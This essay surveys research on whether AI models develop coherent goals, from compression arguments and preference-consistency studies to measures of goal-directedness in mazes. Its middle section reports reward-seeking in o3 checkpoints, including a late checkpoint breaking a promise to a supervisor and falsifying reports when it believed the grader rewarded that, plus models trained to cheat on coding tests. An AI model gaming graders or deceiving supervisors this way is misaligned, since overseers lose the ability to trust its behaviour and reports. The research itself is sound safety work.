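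More recent arguments from simplicity have reached different conclusions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it takes no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. Marks and colleagues think it is simplest for post-training to reuse a character that the base model can already simulate. People have therefore used simplicity to predict a schemer with an arbitrary goal, a reward-seeker and a helpful assistant. These predictions differ partly because simplicity depends on what the network already contains. Similarly, a safety model with 8 billion parameters took only 80 bits to describe once the description language included the original model.

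Published losses don't show which of these predictions is right, because they leave out the length of the model. If training did favour a compact system with a goal, it might do so at a loss of 0.91 as easily as at 0.76. Reaching a very low loss may require so many different skills that separate rules no longer fit into the network, which would strengthen the case for a general search. But the resulting planner could still take its goals from the text.

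### Do more capable models make more consistent choices?

Mazeika and colleagues tested language models directly for coherent preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had the models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model prefers the outcome with the higher one. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A doesn't fit any such function. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular in this way. The preferences of more capable models fitted a utility function better, and the paper concludes that coherent value systems emerge as models improve.

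We would expect part of this trend even without any change in values. A weak model may misread the question or lose track of which option is which, so its answers will contain more contradictions than a better model's. Consistent answers could also come from a model that is good at keeping up a single character, and they don't show that the model would act on the same preferences when doing a task.

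The answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the values models express in surveys can change with small differences in how the questions are presented. A question that allows only two answers can also make near-indifference look like a preference. If a model's ranking of two outcomes reverses when their order in the question changes, it is hard to call that ranking a stable preference.

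Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence from the opposite direction, by studying mistakes. If a model fails because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, it should make the same kind of mistake each time. If it fails because its behaviour is erratic, repeated attempts should go wrong in different ways. They separated the two using a standard formula from statistics:

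error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all the model's errors are systematic and 1 if they are all inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave, for example when someone wants to disconnect it. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were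 much less consistent than the shorter ones, with almost the same accuracy.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent, as statistical theory predicts, because the average of 32 answers has 1/32 the variance of a single answer. But an agent can't use averaging to undo a mistake it has already made, such as deleting a file.

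Error-incoherence can make a more reliable model look more incoherent. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a single test and 0 if it fails. A model that fails every time has a bias² of 1 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. One that passes 90% of the time has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its incoherence is 90%. In this simple case, incoherence equals the pass rate. This effect is unlikely to explain the result for longer reasoning, since accuracy was lower on questions that took more reasoning, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing a weak model with a strong one.

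Inconsistent mistakes can also occur in pursuit of a consistent goal. A chess player always wants to win but blunders differently each time. Hägele and colleagues measured errors against a known correct answer, and thought that training had rewarded nearly what people wanted in these tasks. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve. Their results make it less likely that most present failures come from a single wrong goal, but they don't show that models lack goals.

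Neither study used loss on ordinary text as its scale. *Utility Engineering* used capability, and Hägele and colleagues used model size and the length of reasoning. The one exception was an artificial task, in which Hägele and colleagues trained Transformers of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Next-token loss fell steadily as the Transformers got larger. When they had to follow their own predictions, bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so inconsistency made up a growing share of the remaining error.

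Of the evidence here, this experiment comes closest to testing whether better compression makes a system pursue a goal more coherently. The larger models got closer to the goal, so in absolute terms they pursued it better. But the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Unlike web text, the text they predicted consisted entirely of an optimiser's steps towards one fixed kind of goal, so we can infer little from the result about what a base model would learn from ordinary text.

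### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its own actions. A program called a grader scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on the model's code, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

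Seeking the grader's reward is hard to tell apart from trying to do what the developers want when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards code with single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leaders want double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies use whichever style they think the grader prefers, the grader has more influence on their behaviour than the company's leaders do.

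The documents describe only what the grader and the leaders want, never what AI models do, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. It identified the right target in most tests. But in three of four tests, it failed to show that the model trained to please users preferred them to the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model's training.

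They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders.

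The most worrying result came from a test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
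| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it didn't. A tester who saw only the 9% might conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

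The method also distinguished original models from versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, a cheating version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the average shift was only 15 points in the cheating version, compared with 2 in the original.

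This comes closer to a coherent goal than anything in a base model's loss, because the same preference affects choices about things as different as quotation marks and broken promises. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested, and note that a model may reason about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

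The result may not hold for every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's replication during a training course, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning.

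OpenAI's base-model score can't measure the change in o3, because the checkpoints all come from a single reinforcement learning run that started from one base model. The base model's loss is the same whether the difference in broken promises is 16 points or 78. Base-model loss was also nearly the same for GPT-4o and the far more capable o3. Scoring the later checkpoints on ordinary text wouldn't solve this, because post-training changes a model's probabilities for many reasons, and a different loss wouldn't show which of those reasons had to do with goals.

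### Why some traits spread

The remaining question is why reinforcement learning would favour reward-seeking over honest effort or a collection of narrow tricks. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want researchers to use such measurements to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. One such argument, a hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

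A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which borrows from population genetics, helps to show why this could happen. After each batch of training, a behaviour becomes more likely by an amount that depends on how common it already is and how well it scores:

gain in log-weight = constant × share of attempts × average advantage

A behaviour's advantage is how much better it scores than other attempts at the same task. Suppose one programming environment has a trick that works only there, and the model uses it in 10% of its attempts. In another 1%, the model instead works out what the grader will check. If both behaviours have the same advantage and the model trains only in this environment, training reinforces the trick ten times as fast.

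If the same amount of training is spread over 100 environments, each with its own trick, a given trick gets only a hundredth of the training, so its average gain per batch falls from 0.1 to 0.001 times the advantage. Thinking about the grader works in every environment, so it still gains 0.01 times the advantage, ten times as much as any one trick. But doing the task honestly also works in every environment, so variety favours reward-seeking over honest work only if the grader sometimes rewards something other than honest work or if reward-seeking was more common to begin with.

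The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives an idea of how much variety this takes. When reward-seeking started out rarer, it could still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the diversity by about the same factor.

Pretraining still matters in these models, because a behaviour that never occurs can't be rewarded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the model's behaviour after initial fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, helped predict its final behaviour. Some behaviours became much more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the predictions improved when they also accounted for which behaviours the reward favoured. The report compares predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs.

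A better base model might indirectly make reward-seeking more likely. It probably knows more about how developers train and test AI systems, so it may reason about a grader more often, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that habit. Højmark and colleagues expect models that better understand their own situation to discover reward-seeking more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. But the same knowledge should also help a model work out what its developers want. Which of the two becomes more common depends on what the later training rewards, and that can't be inferred from the base model's loss.

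## Can description length detect a goal in behaviour?

A base model's loss measures how well the model compresses text that people wrote. We can also apply description length to what a system does. An observer records the system's actions and looks for a short description of them. If assuming a goal, such as "it is heading for the north-east corner", allows a much shorter description than a list of moves, that is some evidence that the system has this goal. The method needs only a record of behaviour, so in principle it works for an animal, a chess program or a language model.

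The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This makes it easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at them, which would be hopeless to predict by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals through the nerves.

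Dennett counts such a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If it shows five black bars with nine dots wrong, a sender can describe the bars and list the nine exceptions at about 10 bits each. With enough wrong dots, the list of exceptions becomes so long that mentioning the bars saves no bits. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in this sense.

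### Twenty moves in a maze

Suppose a robot makes 20 moves in a maze on an 8 by 8 grid. The maze has no loops, so from any square there is exactly one best move towards any other. The receiver knows the maze and the starting square. Each move is up, down, left or right, so listing all 20 takes 40 bits.

Naming a target square takes 6 bits because there are 64 squares. The receiver can then work out the best route. The sender must also say how many moves were not the best one (4.4 bits for a number from 0 to 20), which moves these were, and which of the three other directions the robot took each time.

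| Deviations | Bits using the goal | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 | 19 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 |

A robot moving at random would deviate about 15 times, so the goal description would take 48 bits, more than the plain list. The chance that random moves would let this code save 30 bits is at most about one in 17 billion, even though the observer picks the target after seeing the moves.

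So far we have assumed that the receiver already has a route-finding program. If the sender has to include one of, say, 200 bits, the goal description is much longer than a list of the moves in one journey. But the program is sent only once. If the robot keeps going to the same target from different starting squares, and its journeys average 20 moves, the goal description becomes shorter than the list at the sixth journey. Fifty journeys would take 2,000 bits to list, but only about 206 with the program and one target. If every journey had a different target, the program and targets would take 500 bits. The 294-bit difference is evidence that the robot has a single stable goal, in addition to the evidence that it can plan.

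The sender could instead describe the robot's behaviour by putting an arrow on each of the other 63 squares to show which way the robot goes from there. This takes 126 bits and mentions neither a target nor planning, so it is shorter than the goal description for this one maze. If someone moves the walls, the arrows have to change but the target and the route-finding program stay the same, so two mazes take 252 bits with arrows and 206 with the goal. A goal is the better description when it explains choices in many different circumstances.

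### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It describes a device by how it responds to inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is best described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a mechanical one, which would be a huge list of weights.

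The test calculates how probable the observed actions are under each family of hypotheses, averaged over all the devices or all the agents in it. If both families are equally likely at the start:

probability of an agent = P(actions | agents) ÷ [P(actions | agents) + P(actions | devices)]

Each bit by which the agent code is shorter than the device code therefore doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

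Orseau and colleagues tried this on paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to the kind of cell ahead and to their own last move. That gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of fixed responses. Their agents each try to reach one of the four balloons, and make mistakes at an unknown rate. These are the code lengths, converted to bits:

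| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Following walls | 29 | 66 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Indirect route to the blue balloon | 121 | 104 |
| Changing target on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Random moves | 204 | 208 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 950 to 1 in favour of an agent. The indirect route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The path that changed target looked like an agent's only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without switching, the agent code took 133 bits, which was longer than the device code. A system with a goal can look like a device if the observer hasn't considered the right kind of goal.

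For random moves, the test gave a 92% probability of a device. But listing 100 random moves takes 200 bits, so neither description had captured any pattern. A test that compares only two families always favours one of them, so it should also include Dennett's plain list.

This test did not count the agents' route planning against them. Orseau and colleagues also discuss other ways of treating planning. If only program length counts, as in Solomonoff's weighting, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a planner of fixed length, so the agent description can never be shorter than the device description by more than that length. If computing time also counts against devices, but planning still doesn't count against agents, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting each bit of the goal twice. The result depends on what the observer counts against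 a description, so they call the probability subjective.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, without setting up a rival family of devices. They start from a utility function and model systems that pursue it with every possible degree of success. For each degree of success, they use the model that is otherwise as random as possible, so as not to build in extra assumptions. For a single decision, this gives:

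probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the model chooses the best action more and more reliably. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the score of whichever model predicts the system best:

MEG = average log P(actions | goal, best β) − average log P(actions | random choice)

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. MEG is the code length saved by predicting behaviour from the goal instead of assuming random choice. In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80% of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69, or 0.28 bits out of 1. The robot that made 20 perfect moves would score 27.7 nats, or the full 40 bits, because MEG doesn't count the bits needed to specify the goal. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so a raw score is hard to interpret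 without the maximum for that task.

In a small grid world, MEG fell towards zero as more moves became random. It also fell as the target area grew from one square to four, even though the behaviour was optimal each time. More behaviours do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

If we ignore the length of the goal's description and allow any utility function, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for "wanting" to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose which outcomes the utility function may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. This doesn't work well for a language model that only writes text, because its actions and their outcomes are the same text. A system with a strong goal can also get a low score if the observer chooses the wrong outcomes.

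MEG also has trouble distinguishing means from ends. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Another problem is that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, 0.69, as one that always runs towards it. The researchers mention that making the score negative when results are worse than random would fix this, but they left that out for simplicity.

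### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

The mouse that avoids cheese is a mild case of a much more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might work out what people want from what they do. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

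p(R) = π

Many different pairs give the same policy. For the robot in the maze, they include these:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Reaching the target is good | Chooses the best moves for its reward |
| Reaching the target is bad | Chooses the worst moves for its reward |
| Nothing matters | Follows a fixed rule and ignores its reward |
| One point for whatever move the robot in fact makes | Takes the move with the most immediate points |

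All of these pairs give the same move in every situation, so watching the robot for longer can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't pick out the intended pair (the first row) either. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program.

For any planner p, define an anti-planner −p that treats each reward as if it were its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as the original pair. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so its description is about as short as the original's.

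The last two pairs in the table are close to the shortest possible. The shortest pair that fits already contains everything needed to calculate π, so a short extra instruction, such as "ignore the reward" or "give one point for whatever π does", turns it into one of these pairs. The intended pair for a human is probably much longer, because it must specify all of the person's biases, including how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

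The result holds for any programming language in which those extra instructions are short, and penalizing computing time doesn't remove the problem.

This is consistent with the maze example. The shortest program that produces the robot's moves may well contain a target square and a route finder, and we can find them through compression. But compression doesn't determine which part of the program is a desire, because the "fixed rule" in the third row could contain the same target and route finder. This doesn't affect predictions of the robot's next move, but it matters if we want to help the robot get what it wants, or to know what it would do with a better planner. A better planner would still take the robot to the target under the intended pair, but would keep it away under the reversed pair.

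To choose between the pairs, an observer has to assume something that behaviour alone can't establish. Assuming that the system chooses better actions more often than worse ones rules out the reversed pair. Limiting the possible goals to outcomes, like the four balloons, rules out rewards for making whatever moves the system makes. But if we assume that people are nearly rational, we may conclude that someone who keeps failing at something wants to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand one another because they share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they make.

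*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper, points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about an animal's drives in most situations. It is much less clear which drives, if any, to assume for language models.

Looking inside a system can help identify its goal. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know what the parts of the program stood for.

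### Tests on language models

Several recent projects use inverse reinforcement learning to try to recover a language model's reward function from its behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a range of possible rewards and narrows it over successive rounds of evidence. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on pairs of answers that the reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence, which leaves fewer rewards that fit. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward network and searches it for features that encourage cheating. More evidence can narrow the choice of reward once we assume how the model turns rewards into actions, but behaviour alone cannot confirm that assumption if Armstrong and Mindermann are right.

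Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take the goal from the prompt and measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only roughly. Suppose random choices give 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most did worse than their skills should have allowed. The score separates lack of effort from lack of skill, which MEG doesn't do, but it is not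 a code length and doesn't measure goals that aren't in the prompt.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b navigate to a goal square in grids much like the maze above. In mazes without loops, the model chose the best move 67% of the time. At that rate, knowing the goal saves about 0.55 of the 2 bits otherwise needed to describe each move.

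The model was also drawn to keys. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's few wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer could therefore describe the model's behaviour more briefly by including this attraction to keys, although it is not part of the goal in the prompt.

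### What a positive result would mean

If naming a goal saves many bits, the goal is a useful description of the recorded behaviour, but the system may not store the goal anywhere. Dennett compares this to a bird's wing, whose shape follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. In a single maze, a robot that follows 63 arrows behaves exactly like one with a target and a planner.

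Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal in gpt-oss-20b's activations. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from them, and it got about 75% of the cells right. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 58% were right in the reconstructed one, so many of the mistakes may have come from an inaccurate map rather than a weak goal. But changing the activations in a single layer didn't alter the model's moves, and only changing all layers at once did, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the map the probe found.

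A goal that fits a system's past behaviour may also fail to predict what it will do in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that this can happen even if we know the goal and the system pursues it perfectly. They imagine a medical AI that wants the best results for its patients and knows exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary use. Doctors then ask it to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done and seen. In one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The AI would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it had learned, and we can't tell which one it learned from its past behaviour.

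*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also notes that there are usually several ways to describe the same system as an agent. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that we can measure only how well a formal model fits.

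Observers who agree on the record and the description language can all check how many bits a goal saves. But if the maze has only ever contained one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves, so their description lengths differ only in how briefly the chosen language expresses each goal. To tell the goals apart, the observer has to change the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with bread.
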